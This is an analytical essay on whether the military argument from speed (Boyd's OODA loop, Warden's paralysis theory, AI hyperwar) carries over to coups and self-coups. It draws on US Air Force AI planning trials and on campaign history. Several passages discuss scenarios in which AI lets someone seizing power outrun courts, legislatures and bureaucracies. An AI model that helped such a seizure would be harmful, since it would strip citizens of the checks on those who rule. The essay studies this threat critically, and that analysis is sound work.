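# Tempo, decision cycles and hyperwar: does the military argument from speed apply to seizures of political power?

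## The argument and its terms

The argument from speed is the claim in military theory that a side which acts faster than its opponent can decide will confuse that opponent, then paralyse it, and finally make it collapse. American officers and defence analysts gave the argument its modern form in the 1970s and 1980s, and since 2017 writers on AI have extended it to machines that act faster than any person can react. In the political version that now circulates, someone who moved quickly enough could take control of a state before the courts, the legislature or the public could respond, and AI could provide the necessary speed. Political commentators have also borrowed the argument's vocabulary, including the word "blitzkrieg".

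### Terms from military theory

Tempo is the rate at which one side changes the situation that the other side must respond to. An army that attacks at a new point every six hours has a higher tempo than one that attacks once a day, even if its vehicles are slower. The U.S. Marine Corps' basic doctrine manual, *Warfighting*, distinguishes tempo from speed over distance and says that "it is relative speed that matters rather than absolute speed". A side can therefore gain by slowing its opponent as well as by speeding up. The manual also says that no force can keep up a high rate indefinitely, so combat tends to alternate between fast and slow periods.

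A decision cycle is the series of steps an actor repeats in responding to events. The actor observes, orients (makes sense of its observations using experience, culture and prior beliefs), decides, acts, and then observes again. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised this scheme, which soldiers call the OODA loop after its initials. To act "inside" an opponent's cycle is to change the situation again before the opponent has finished responding to the last change. Boyd (2018) wanted this because the adversary can then no longer form a mental picture that matches what is happening, as he explained in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, briefing slides that Air University Press published after his death.

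Response lag is the time between an act and when a response to it takes effect. It covers much more than deliberation. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics* counts a battalion staff that plans for a day as slower than one that plans for an hour, and a tank battalion that refuels in three hours as slower than one that needs two. A court's lag likewise includes the time it takes for someone to file a complaint, for the court to hear the case and rule, and for officials to obey.

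Lag and tempo together determine how many times the situation changes before a response takes effect. If one side changes the situation every three days and the other has a response lag of fifteen days, each response takes effect five changes after the one that prompted it. With a lag of two days, each response takes effect before the next change. A response is stale if it no longer fits because the situation changed during its preparation. Lag alone does not make a response stale. An order to hold a bridge goes stale once the enemy has crossed upstream, but an order to bring up more fuel is probably as useful as it was before.

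On these numbers, the slower side is always five changes behind. William Lind's *Maneuver Warfare Handbook*, which summarises Boyd's theory for Marine officers, makes the stronger claim that the slower party "falls farther and farther behind" until it ceases to be effective. For the gap to widen, the lag has to grow during the contest. A backlog of unanswered moves could lengthen it, and so could the confusion Boyd wanted to cause, since an actor that no longer trusts its own picture of events takes longer to orient. Military writers call the end state strategic paralysis, in which an opponent still has forces but can no longer direct them coherently.

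Hyperwar is war in which AI makes most decisions, so that the time between observing and acting nearly disappears. MeriTalk (2018), a news site on government technology, traces the word at least to the Second World War, when it meant fighting in several theatres at once. The present sense dates from "On Hyperwar", an article by the retired Marine general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, which C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) covered soon after it appeared. Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, later described a conflict so automated that it would "collapse the decision action loop". Elsewhere they write of minimising human decision-making in "the vast majority of processes" that war requires, so they expect people to keep some decisions.

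A fait accompli is an act completed before others can respond, so that they must reverse it instead of preventing it. Strategists use the term mostly for seizures of land. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of that political scientist's book *Taking Territory*, describes a shift since 1945 from large conquests towards seizures of small regions by states that then try to avoid a war. Speed works differently in a fait accompli than in Boyd's scheme, because a single quick act can be enough and the victim need not be confused. The victim may understand what has happened and have a fitting response ready, but decline to use it because forcing someone out is usually harder than keeping them out would have been.

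### Coups, self-coups and checks

A seizure of power means taking or extending control of a state outside its constitutional rules. It has two main forms, and the person in a hurry is a challenger trying to take power in one and an incumbent trying to extend it in the other.

The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a standard list of coups, define a coup as an open and unlawful attempt to remove the serving head of government, made by soldiers or "other elites within the state apparatus". This excludes street revolutions and foreign invasions, because the plotters must already hold a place inside the state. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents control power for at least seven days. After an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they entered the case provisionally and left its outcome to be coded within the week. The seven-day threshold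 is a good measure of whether plotters took power, but a poor measure of whether they could rule.

In a self-coup, a sitting leader removes the limits on their own power, for instance by closing the legislature or dismissing the judges. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, assembled 147 verified cases between 1950 and 2022. He defines self-coups as rapid, illegal power grabs by national leaders who aim to weaken the institutions that counterbalance them. He distinguishes them from ordinary coups and from incremental takeovers, in which an incumbent weakens the same institutions gradually. Jancuk (2026), in *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed*, also includes speed in the definition of *autogolpe*, the Spanish word for a self-coup.

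Coup plotters begin without the authority to give orders to the state as a whole, and they must get it before the government can turn loyal forces on them. A leader staging a self-coup already has that authority, but other people may declare the new orders unlawful or not carry them out.

Those other people are checks. A check is any person or body able to block, annul or refuse an act of those in power: a court, a legislature, an agency, an army unit, the public. The definition is wider than the constitutional phrase "checks and balances" because subordinates do much of the blocking in practice, for example when a colonel keeps the troops in barracks. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, includes the partial independence of the bureaucracy among the internal checks on which American government has relied.

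### The argument in four premises

With these terms the political version of the argument from speed takes four steps.

1. Whoever acts inside an opponent's decision cycle makes that opponent's responses stale.
2. Stale responses bring confusion, then paralysis, then collapse.
3. The checks on a ruler are an opponent in the same sense.
4. AI can make the decision cycle of someone seizing power far shorter than that of any check.

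Therefore a seizure of power at machine speed could outrun every check.

The steps in the argument come from separate literatures, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The evidence for stale responses, and for the collapse that supposedly follows them, comes from military doctrine and campaign studies. The U.S. Marine Corps wants a pace at which the enemy's reactions come "increasingly late", and it names "panic and paralysis" as the ultimate goal. Boyd's list of effects, at the start of *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, runs from uncertainty, doubt and mistrust to panic and chaos. But manuals are written to instruct, and their examples illustrate a belief more than they test it. The *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* bases its account on Leuctra, Cannae, France in 1940 and the air war over Korea, and it credits the faster side with the victory every time. Campaign studies can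 also include wars where the faster side lost, or where the slower side responded late and clumsily but held together. Staleness and collapse therefore need separate evidence.

The third premise extends the argument from war to politics, and it depends on the words "in the same sense". Manoeuvre warfare, the style of fighting built on Boyd's ideas, aims to leave an enemy whose parts "may remain untouched but cannot function as part of a cohesive whole". For the premise to hold, the checks on a ruler must depend on acting together roughly as an army does, and their responses must lose value when they come late. Coup research helps test this by showing who has stopped seizures of power and how soon they had to act. Comparing institutions can help establish how a supreme court, a ministry or a crowd reaches a decision, and whether any of them can keep working once another has stopped.

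The evidence on the fourth premise includes scenarios and systems already in use. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most explicit scenario. An AI system that thought ten times as fast as a person, and worked twenty-four hours a day instead of eight, would do thirty days of human thinking in one. At a hundred times human speed, it would do three hundred. These figures cover only thinking, but a decision cycle also includes acting, so evidence for the premise has to account for things like the time it takes for troops to move or officials to comply. It also has to cover both sides, since a check with its own AI may shorten its own lag. Speed is a secondary theme in the paper, which mainly concerns whom AI systems obey and who has access to the strongest ones.

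The evidence is firmer on a narrower point, that the US executive branch has adopted AI widely. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the government's own inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the branch as of 13 April 2026, with 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot. The inventory does not measure how much faster any office now makes decisions. Lawyers have begun to connect adoption with speed, as in a LawAI post on presidential power that raises the problem that systems working "at machine speed" behind national-security secrecy pose for oversight.

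### Three claims about speed

People who say that speed matters in a seizure of power may mean that it helps, so that the faster of two otherwise similar attempts has the better chance. They may mean that it is necessary, so that slow attempts fail. Or they may mean that it is sufficient, so that a fast enough attempt succeeds whatever else it lacks, including soldiers, allies or public support.

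Military writing shifts between treating speed as helpful, necessary and sufficient. The U.S. Marine Corps manual calls speed "a weapon", which means that it helps. A few lines later it calls speed "a prerequisite for maneuver and for surprise", which makes it necessary for one style of fighting but not for winning, since the manual also recognises victory by attrition. The *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* comes close to treating speed as sufficient, because on its account a consistently faster side needs only to keep repeating its decision cycle until the enemy loses cohesion. The popular slogan "the shorter OODA loop always wins" makes that claim outright, and INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, calls it an over-simplification of Boyd. In the literature on coups, Edward Luttwak's 1968 handbook on how to stage one leans towards treating speed as necessary.

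Taken strictly, the four premises lead to the strongest of the three claims. If outrunning a check makes it collapse, and AI lets a plotter outrun every check, then the plotter needs nothing else. Someone who believes only that speed helps can still worry about AI, but can conclude only that faster machines would make an attempt more likely to succeed, by an amount that depends on what else the plotters have.

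The claims also differ in what would refute them. One slow seizure that succeeded is enough to refute the claim that speed is necessary. One fast seizure that failed should refute the claim that speed is sufficient, but a defender can always reply that it was not fast enough, so the claim is testable only if its defender says beforehand how fast a seizure must be. The claim that speed helps is the most modest and in some ways the hardest to check. Plotters with strong support inside the army can usually move quickly because of that support, so even if quick coups succeed more often, the reason might be the support rather than the speed.

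Goldsmith counts only rapid power grabs as self-coups, so all 147 of his cases would be fast even if speed made no difference to the outcome. Finding out whether a leader must move quickly to escape the limits on office requires looking at the incremental takeovers that his list leaves out.

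## Military theory, from Boyd's decision cycle to AI hyperwar

The argument from speed began with fighter aircraft. In the Korean War, American pilots shot down about ten MiGs for every aircraft they lost, according to Grant Hammond's introduction to Boyd's briefings. Boyd flew there at the end of the war and spent years trying to explain the result. Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote his doctorate on Boyd, tells the story in the opening primer of *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), his and Brown's edition of Boyd's lectures. Boyd credited good training, a cockpit with a clear view, and the American fighters' ability to switch quickly from one manoeuvre to another. He called these switches "fast transients". A pilot who reversed a turn before the MiG had finished following it gained a small advantage each time, even if the MiG could fly just as fast in a straight line.

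Boyd retired from the Air Force in 1975 and began to apply the idea to armies. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, names two other cases that set Boyd thinking, the Israeli raid on Entebbe airport in 1976 and the German defeat of France in 1940. Boyd turned this work into "Patterns of Conflict", a briefing he revised until 1987. Osinga thinks its timing helped. American officers had come out of Vietnam without a convincing doctrine and faced a Soviet army in Europe that was too large to wear down, and Boyd offered them a way to win with a smaller force.

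### From confusion to collapse

Boyd's charts, many of which Richards reproduces, describe a chain of effects that starts when the opponent's understanding of the situation falls behind events. The opponent's orders fail, and its officers begin to doubt the reports they receive and then the colleagues who send them. Without trust they stop coordinating, and the army breaks into isolated parts that the attacker can surround one at a time. In *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, Brian Price reads Boyd's list of effects as a spiral that an attacker can drive an opponent down.

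Speed is only part of what starts the chain. Boyd never formally defined "operating inside" an opponent's loop. In *Boyd's OODA Loop*, Richards (2020) could find nothing closer to a definition than a line advising commanders to act "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". An artillery barrage that moves forward every ten minutes is fast, but the defenders can predict its next move. Richards also adds menace, presumably because an opponent who feels puzzled but safe has little reason to panic.

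Trust matters more in the chain than the popular version suggests. In the slides now online as *organic design keynote* (2026), Boyd cites the German general Hermann Balck on bonds "based upon trust, not mistrust", which let subordinates use their imagination while still serving their commander's aim. A battalion commander who trusts the plan and the neighbouring units can attack an opening at once, while one who trusts neither will ask headquarters and wait. Mistrust therefore makes an army slower as well as less coordinated, which is probably the best explanation of how a constant lag could turn into a growing one.

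One of Boyd's examples is the Mongol invasion of Khwarezm, in Central Asia, in 1219 and 1220. The Mongols had fewer men and split them into widely separated columns, which would normally let an enemy defeat the columns one at a time. Richards redraws Boyd's map as the Khwarezmian leader would have seen it, with the words "rumor" and "terror" in place of the columns. A ruler who does not know where the enemy is cannot concentrate his forces against any part of it. But Boyd credits the Mongols with better mobility, communications, intelligence and leadership, and with calculated terror, so we cannot tell from this case how much speed contributed by itself.

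Boyd saw the same chain in guerrilla wars, although some of them lasted for decades. Guerrillas strike and vanish before a regular army can react, so their tempo is high in each encounter even when the war is slow. He listed twelve successes and five failures for blitzkrieg campaigns, and the same numbers for guerrilla campaigns. These counts are weaker evidence than they look because Boyd picked the cases himself. He counted the German invasion of Russia twice, as a success for 1941 and as a failure for the winter that followed. He also counted Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a success, although the defending army stayed in its barracks.

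### Orientation and pace

For about twenty years Boyd described the loop to audiences as four steps in a row, without ever drawing it. When he sketched it in 1995, he put orientation at the centre and drew an arrow from it straight to action, bypassing decision. He called this link "implicit guidance and control". A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road uses this link, having learned from years of driving what the ball means. Richards writes that most actions in a conflict should come about this way, since an explicit decision takes time and gives the opponent a chance to interfere.

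Boyd's reasons for putting orientation first go back to his 1976 essay "Destruction and Creation". Using Gödel's work in logic and Heisenberg's in physics, he argued that nobody can be sure of a picture of the world by examining it from the inside. People have to keep testing their picture against events, and take it apart and rebuild it when it fails. Osinga compares this with Karl Popper's account of science as a cycle of hypothesis and test. On this view, a shorter cycle doesn't help a commander whose picture is wrong, and may only lead to the wrong order being given sooner.

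The emphasis on orientation also changes the advice about pace. Boyd borrowed from Sun Tzu a distinction between *cheng*, the action an opponent expects, and *ch'i*, the surprise. A commander may spend a long time on the expected action, keeping the opponent's attention fixed on it, and then deliver the surprise very fast. Richards points out that insurgents often slow a war down on purpose. He also cites research showing that car companies shortened the whole design process by delaying decisions until they would not need to revise them.

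Richards goes further and says Boyd never claimed that the faster loop gives a decisive advantage. That is hard to reconcile with Boyd's charts in Richards's own presentation. In one, Boyd tells commanders who want to win to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm" than their adversaries. Another, from a 1976 briefing on air combat, ends with "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Officers who quote Boyd on speed are quoting something he wrote, though he seems to have begun with speed and later made it depend on orientation.

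### Warden's route to paralysis

John Warden, another US Air Force colonel, proposed a way to strategic paralysis that depends much less on the enemy's state of mind. In "The Enemy as a System" (1995), Warden describes a hostile state as five concentric rings. Leadership is at the centre, surrounded by essentials such as electricity and oil, then transport and other infrastructure, then the population, and finally the armed forces. Armies traditionally had to fight through the outer ring to reach the rest. Warden argues that aircraft with precise weapons can hit the inner rings from the first hour, and that they should hit many targets there at nearly the same time, which he calls parallel attack.

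Timing matters because a country can repair damage between attacks. If it loses one power station a week, it can fix each one, move its air defences and learn from the attack. If it loses most of its grid, telephone exchanges and command bunkers in one night, it may have no means of organising repairs. Warden's diagram puts leadership at the centre, so the obvious first move is what strategists call decapitation, which means killing, capturing or cutting off an opponent's leaders in the hope that the rest will stop functioning.

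Warden preferred physical targets because planners can count them. He treated an enemy's effort as the product of its physical means and its morale, so morale no longer matters once the means fall close to zero. Boyd wanted the enemy's officers to misunderstand events, whereas Warden wanted to stop them from sending orders, even if they understood events perfectly. David Fadok's *John Boyd and John Warden* (1995) describes this as the difference between attacking the process of command and attacking its physical form.

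The argument's weak point is its comparison of a state with a body. Unlike a body that loses its brain, an organisation can replace a lost leader with a deputy, and commanders who expect to lose contact can leave standing orders. An enemy's ability to function without its leadership therefore depends on how much its parts relied on that leadership beforehand. The first large test was the 1991 war against Iraq, for which Warden's staff drafted an early air plan.

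### A stale response in numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how lag and tempo combine. Suppose a response takes time L to prepare and carry out, and the other side changes the situation once every T. About L/T changes then happen before the response takes effect. If each change spoils the response with probability p, the response survives each change with probability 1 − p. The chance that it still fits when it arrives is

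(1 − p)^(L/T).

As an illustration with invented numbers, a division needs six hours to mount a counterattack, so L = 6. The enemy shifts its main effort every two hours, so T = 2, and each shift has an even chance of making the counterattack pointless, so p = 0.5. Three shifts occur in six hours, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The counterattack has a 12.5% chance of still being useful. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

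| Case | L (hours) | T (hours) | p | Chance that the response fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Enemy doubles its tempo | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Division halves its lag | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 35.4% |
| Enemy's shifts are easy to predict | 6 | 2 | 0.1 | 72.9% |

Boyd's emphasis on irregularity applies to the last row. A fast enemy does little harm if the staff can guess its next move and plan for it. A high tempo makes responses stale only when p is high too, and p depends on surprise, deception and how well the defenders understand what they see.

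The formula applies only if the response has to fit the current situation. For a minefield across the only road through a valley, p is close to zero, and the same may be true of some court orders. The calculation also assumes that the changes are independent and that nobody can adjust the response on the way.

The formula does not produce a collapse either. As long as L, T and p stay the same, the slower side keeps getting about one response in eight right. If it prepares ten responses in succession, the chance that at least one fits is about 74%. For it to collapse as Boyd described, its failures have to damage it, either by making L longer or by destroying the forces that carry out its responses. That may well happen in a battle, where a failed counterattack loses men and tanks. A slower side that loses little from each failure and can try again is in a much better position.

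### Whether there is a loop to get inside

The British officer Jim Storr, whom Richards quotes at length, rejected the whole idea. Divisions in the 1991 Gulf War and other operations of the time reacted much faster than the loop would predict. A division seems to need at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, so its loop ought to last at least 36 hours. Storr explained this by saying that headquarters observe, orient and act continuously and make decisions now and then as the need arises, rather than waiting for one action to finish before they look around again. "There is no OODA loop," he concluded, so a force cannot get inside its enemy's loop. Storr also argued, according to Osinga, that an army makes many decisions at once at different levels.

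A staff that observes continuously can correct a response while preparing it, which shortens the lag in the formula. If the division in the example can redirect its counterattack until one hour before contact, the relevant lag is one hour instead of six, and the chance that the response fits rises from 12.5% to about 71%. Storr's point therefore considerably weakens the argument from speed. Some lag remains, because even a headquarters that observes continuously needs time to turn a battalion around.

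Osinga and Richards reply that Storr has refuted a caricature. The circle with four boxes is not in Boyd's briefings, and the 1995 sketch has the same continuous flow that Storr describes. Osinga says the popular version misunderstands Boyd by reducing a theory about how organisations adapt to a contest of speed. But the critics did not invent that version, which also appears in American defence policy. Osinga quotes *Joint Vision 2010*, a policy document from 1996, which promised "OODA-loop dominance", meaning going through the four steps much more quickly than an opponent.

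The defence also makes the theory harder to test. Richards writes that anyone who produces confusion, paralysis and collapse in an opponent is operating inside that opponent's loop, however one draws the loop. If so, whether an army had an enemy inside its loop depends by definition on whether it collapsed, and no outcome can count against the theory. A testable version would require measuring tempo or lag separately from the result.

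James Hasik (2013) called Boyd's method argument by analogy, because Boyd moved from dogfights to whole wars and borrowed theorems from physics. Thomas Hughes, in "The Cult of the Quick" (2001), doubted that speed counts for much in strategy or in long wars. Osinga concedes part of this criticism, writing that Boyd "used (or cherry-picked) history" to support patterns he had first noticed in the air. Osinga also says in Boyd's favour that "Patterns of Conflict" covers failures and countermeasures as well as victories, and that Boyd expected opponents to learn.

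Richards, one of Boyd's most committed advocates, writes that Boyd's destructive effects suit conflicts "where the outcome is decided only among the opponents themselves". Voters also help decide the outcome in politics, as customers do in business. Confusing and frightening a rival in these settings may achieve nothing, or it may offend the people whose support decides the contest. Even a supporter of Boyd's theory can therefore doubt that it carries over to politics.

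### Hyperwar and flash war

Warden also gave the word hyperwar a meaning distinct from both its earlier wartime usage and its present one. In a 1992 essay on air power after the Gulf War, he called that conflict the first hyperwar because stealth aircraft and precise weapons had let the attacker hit an enemy's key points almost simultaneously. People still made the decisions in that war, whereas machines make most of them in the hyperwar that Allen and Husain described in 2017. Their article opens with an imagined drone swarm attacking an American destroyer, which fails to detect the drones because a cyberattack has already blinded its systems.

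Allen and Husain base their argument on concurrency as well as speed. A human staff can follow only a few developments at a time, but software can follow thousands and coordinate the responses to all of them. In the formula, AI would shorten L for the side that has it and T for the opponent, who would face more changes in the same time. Travel time limits this advantage. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to reach a target 50 kilometres away, however quickly a machine chose the target. The thesis fits cyberattacks and radio jamming best because they have hardly any travel time.

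Chinese officers reached a similar idea independently. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes its title from a term in Chinese military writing. Chen Hanghui, of a Chinese army command college, described a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with machine-driven combat and armies have to hand most decisions to machines. The argument is that commanders may prefer to keep control but fear losing to an enemy who gives it up.

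Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, draws a different lesson from the same speed. In *Army of None* (2018), he warns of a "flash war" and compares it with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and the Dow Jones index fell by almost a thousand points within minutes, without anyone intending it, before recovering most of the loss. A rule at the Chicago futures exchange that paused trading for five seconds helped stop the slide, and regulators later added more such circuit breakers. Two hostile armies have no equivalent authority to impose a pause. If their machines misread each other's moves and respond immediately, fighting could spread before either government has decided to fight.

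Flash war and hyperwar are hard to combine into one prediction. Allen and Husain expect speed to favour the faster side, whereas in Scharre's scenario both sides lose control, and the faster one may lose it sooner. The market comparison is also limited because nobody can cancel a strike that has landed, whereas a court or an exchange can cancel a sale later, as exchanges did with thousands of trades in 2010. However, most weapons take longer to act than a sale, which takes effect in milliseconds, so people have some time to step in.

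### Trials of AI planning aids

The best public evidence on how much AI shortens military planning comes from the US Air Force. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams, most of them from private companies, had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers who match aircraft and weapons to tasks during an operation. Crews of battle managers worked through simulated scenarios with and without the tools. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, combined several tools.

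| Trial | Task | People alone | With AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Mixed battle-management problems | Baseline run | Seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Level with people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing weapons for targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Level with people overall; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute | Best tool 97% valid |
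| MASH, May 2026 | Three planning functions in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in that time, by one officer's account | Analysis still under way |

In DASH 1, a staff of Americans and Canadians worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice, and a second crew working in the opposite order would have shown how much.

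The size of the speed-up in DASH 2 depends on what is measured. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used the times in the table, which Major General Robert Claude gave to reporters, to calculate that the software produced plans 400 times as fast. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that recommendations came sixteen times faster. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software as about as accurate as people, and reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude was more cautious, saying that some of the plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle,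 such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and an officer in a hurry could easily miss them.

Software can generate more options than officers have time to review. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who gave each one ten seconds would need 50 minutes for a single problem. In practice officers have to rely on the software's ranking and look only at the top of the list, so the software does much of the choosing.

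DASH 3 produced the most striking result, because the best tool was more accurate than the people as well as faster. The times and validity figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. Ohlund listed the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately stressed the crews and gave them problems outside their normal training, including electronic warfare and a drifting Navy ship. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and converted all of it beforehand. The 97% is also the best score among several tools, while the 48% describes human plans in general.

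These caveats reduce the software's estimated lead, but the lead is still real, since actual wars also bring stress and unfamiliar problems. The trials leave open how much faster a whole operation would become. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that a force can carry out, and the force must then do the flying, refuelling and other work the plan requires.

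In the earlier illustration, if planning takes 19 of the division's 360 minutes and software cuts it to one, the lag falls from six hours to 5.7, and the chance that the counterattack fits rises from 12.5% to 13.9%. If staff work takes up five of the six hours and software removes nearly all of it, the chance rises to about 71%. Faster planning therefore helps much more when planning takes up most of the lag than when movement does.

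MASH began to address this by linking a tool that identified objects, one that matched weapons to them and one that wrote plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. This gain of about five or six times is much smaller than the 400-fold gain in DASH 2, and perhaps closer to what a longer chain of work would allow. A further trial followed in July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026).

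### Human judgement

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, dispute the conclusion that faster machines will push people out of war. In "Prediction and Judgment" (*International Security*, 2022), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a shape on a radar screen is a missile. Judgement settles what matters, such as how many civilian deaths a target is worth risking. When one ingredient of a product gets cheaper, people use more of it and the other ingredients gain in value. Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this reasoning to AI, which makes prediction easier, and expect good data and sound judgement to become more important.

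They also say automation should work for tasks with good data and clear goals, such as routine supply. When the data is good but the goals are disputed, people and machines have to work together. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because armies are tempted to automate too early. In March 2003, for example, the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait knew exactly what they wanted to shoot down, but their system misidentified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

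In "Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines" (2022), James Johnson uses Boyd's theory to make a related argument. He accepts that AI can speed up observing and acting, but he argues that orientation requires an understanding of an opponent's culture, history and intentions, which machines cannot reliably supply. He expects the human role to matter more as armies rely on AI for more of their decisions.

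The half of Johnson's argument that depends on what machines cannot do is now dated. By September 2025 a tool could take in an unfamiliar briefing and plan across air, sea and space more accurately than trained officers under pressure. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument holds up better, because it depends less on the quality of the software. The DASH tools ranked their options by the commander's intent, which people had written. A tool that scores 97% on valid plans has met a standard someone else set, but it has not chosen what the operation is for. Ohlund seems to see the next difficulty similarly. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, he says later trials will present problems with no perfect answer, in which officers have to weigh one aim against another.

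Supporters of the hyperwar thesis can reasonably reply that people can make many of these judgements in advance and write them into rules, as navies do when they set a ship's missile defences to fire automatically. The disagreement is then about how long such rules stay appropriate once fighting starts. Rules for missile defence may stay appropriate for the whole engagement. But when a campaign's political aims shift from week to week, somebody has to keep rewriting the rules, and the time that person takes becomes part of L again.

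Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to attack the data and institutions that AI depends on, so they predict uncertainty and friction rather than the quick robotic victories others foresee. An enemy that cannot plan as fast may still feed false data to the faster side's sensors. The machines would then act quickly on the kind of mistaken picture of events that Boyd wanted the slower side to have.

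## What wars show about speed and collapse

Wars can test the argument's first two premises, that speed makes an opponent's responses outdated and that outdated responses lead to collapse. Who governed afterwards also matters for the political version, because a plotter wants to run the state and gains little from only disorganising it.

### France, 1940

The German defeat of France is the theory's best case because the attackers had no great advantage in numbers. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (English edition 2005), the military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts about 2,400 German tanks and about 4,200 Allied ones. The attack began on 10 May 1940. German armoured divisions fought their way across the river Meuse around Sedan three days later and reached the Channel coast on 20 May, which cut off the best French and British troops in Belgium.

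French responses were out of date by the time troops could carry them out, much as Boyd described. On the evening of 13 May, commanders near Sedan began preparing a counterattack with two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks. The troops spent the night moving up and waiting for orders. Only half were ready the next morning, and by then German tanks had crossed the Meuse and met them on the way. A stronger armoured division arrived later that day, but its corps commander postponed the attack and spread the tanks along a front of about 20 kilometres. Panic also played a part. Gunners of the French 55th Division had fled on the 13th after hearing that German tanks were on the ridge at Bulson, although no German tank had yet crossed the river.

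Historians disagree about how much of this was due to speed. Surprise about where the Germans would attack explains a good deal. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had sent his best mobile divisions into Belgium and the Netherlands, leaving reservists to hold Sedan. Ernest May, in *Strange Victory* (2000), blames French intelligence, which failed to turn signs of an attack through the Ardennes forest into a warning commanders would act on. A slower German advance would still have met weak divisions at Sedan, though Gamelin would have had longer to reinforce them. Frieser adds that nobody had planned the campaign as a lightning war. Generals such as Heinz Guderian kept driving west while their nervous superiors told them to stop.

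Stephen Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021) disputes the history that Boyd relied on. Much of it came from the British writer Basil Liddell Hart and from German generals' accounts after the war, and Robinson argues that both were distorted. Liddell Hart wanted credit for inspiring the German methods, and the generals wanted to repair their reputations. In Robinson's view, the German army aimed to surround and destroy enemy forces in battle, and the idea that it was trying to paralyse commanders' minds came later.

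Robinson may well be right about what the Germans intended, but the gunners at Bulson ran away whether or not the Germans had planned it. The fighting in June is better evidence for his side. The French army, now under Maxime Weygand, fortified villages along the Somme and the Aisne and fought stubbornly for several days. It had recovered from its confusion but still lost, with about half as many divisions as the Germans. So the confusion of May seems to have mattered mainly because it let the Germans capture or drive out an irreplaceable part of the Allied armies.

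A French government that still functioned then handed Germany political control. Some ministers wanted to continue the war from North Africa, but Marshal Philippe Pétain, who became premier on 16 June 1940, asked for an armistice. Its terms obliged French officials in the occupied zone to comply with German orders. Poland's army had also lost within weeks in 1939, but its government went abroad and never surrendered, and an underground state answered to it throughout the occupation. Leaders in both countries could still choose how to respond to military defeat, and Pétain's choice gave Germany the use of a working administration.

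### Iraq, 1991 and 2003

In the Gulf War of 1991, coalition aircraft bombed Iraq for about six weeks, quickly crippling its air defences and destroying key parts of its command network. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) shows that the Iraqi army still moved its reserves, so it was not paralysed as Warden's theory predicts. The Tawakalna division of the elite Republican Guard took up a new blocking position on 24 February, two days before American armour reached it, and counterattacked after losing that position. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks had survived the bombing.

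The Guard's stand was still a disaster. Near a map line called 73 Easting, an American cavalry troop with nine tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Biddle, an American defence analyst, attributes such results to Iraqi mistakes that allowed new weapons to work almost as well as they did on a test range. US Marines in 1960s tanks also suffered few losses, so the newest equipment cannot be the whole explanation. The Tawakalna division responded on time and in roughly the right place, which matters for the argument from speed. It failed because it fought badly against a better-armed enemy. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after the war.

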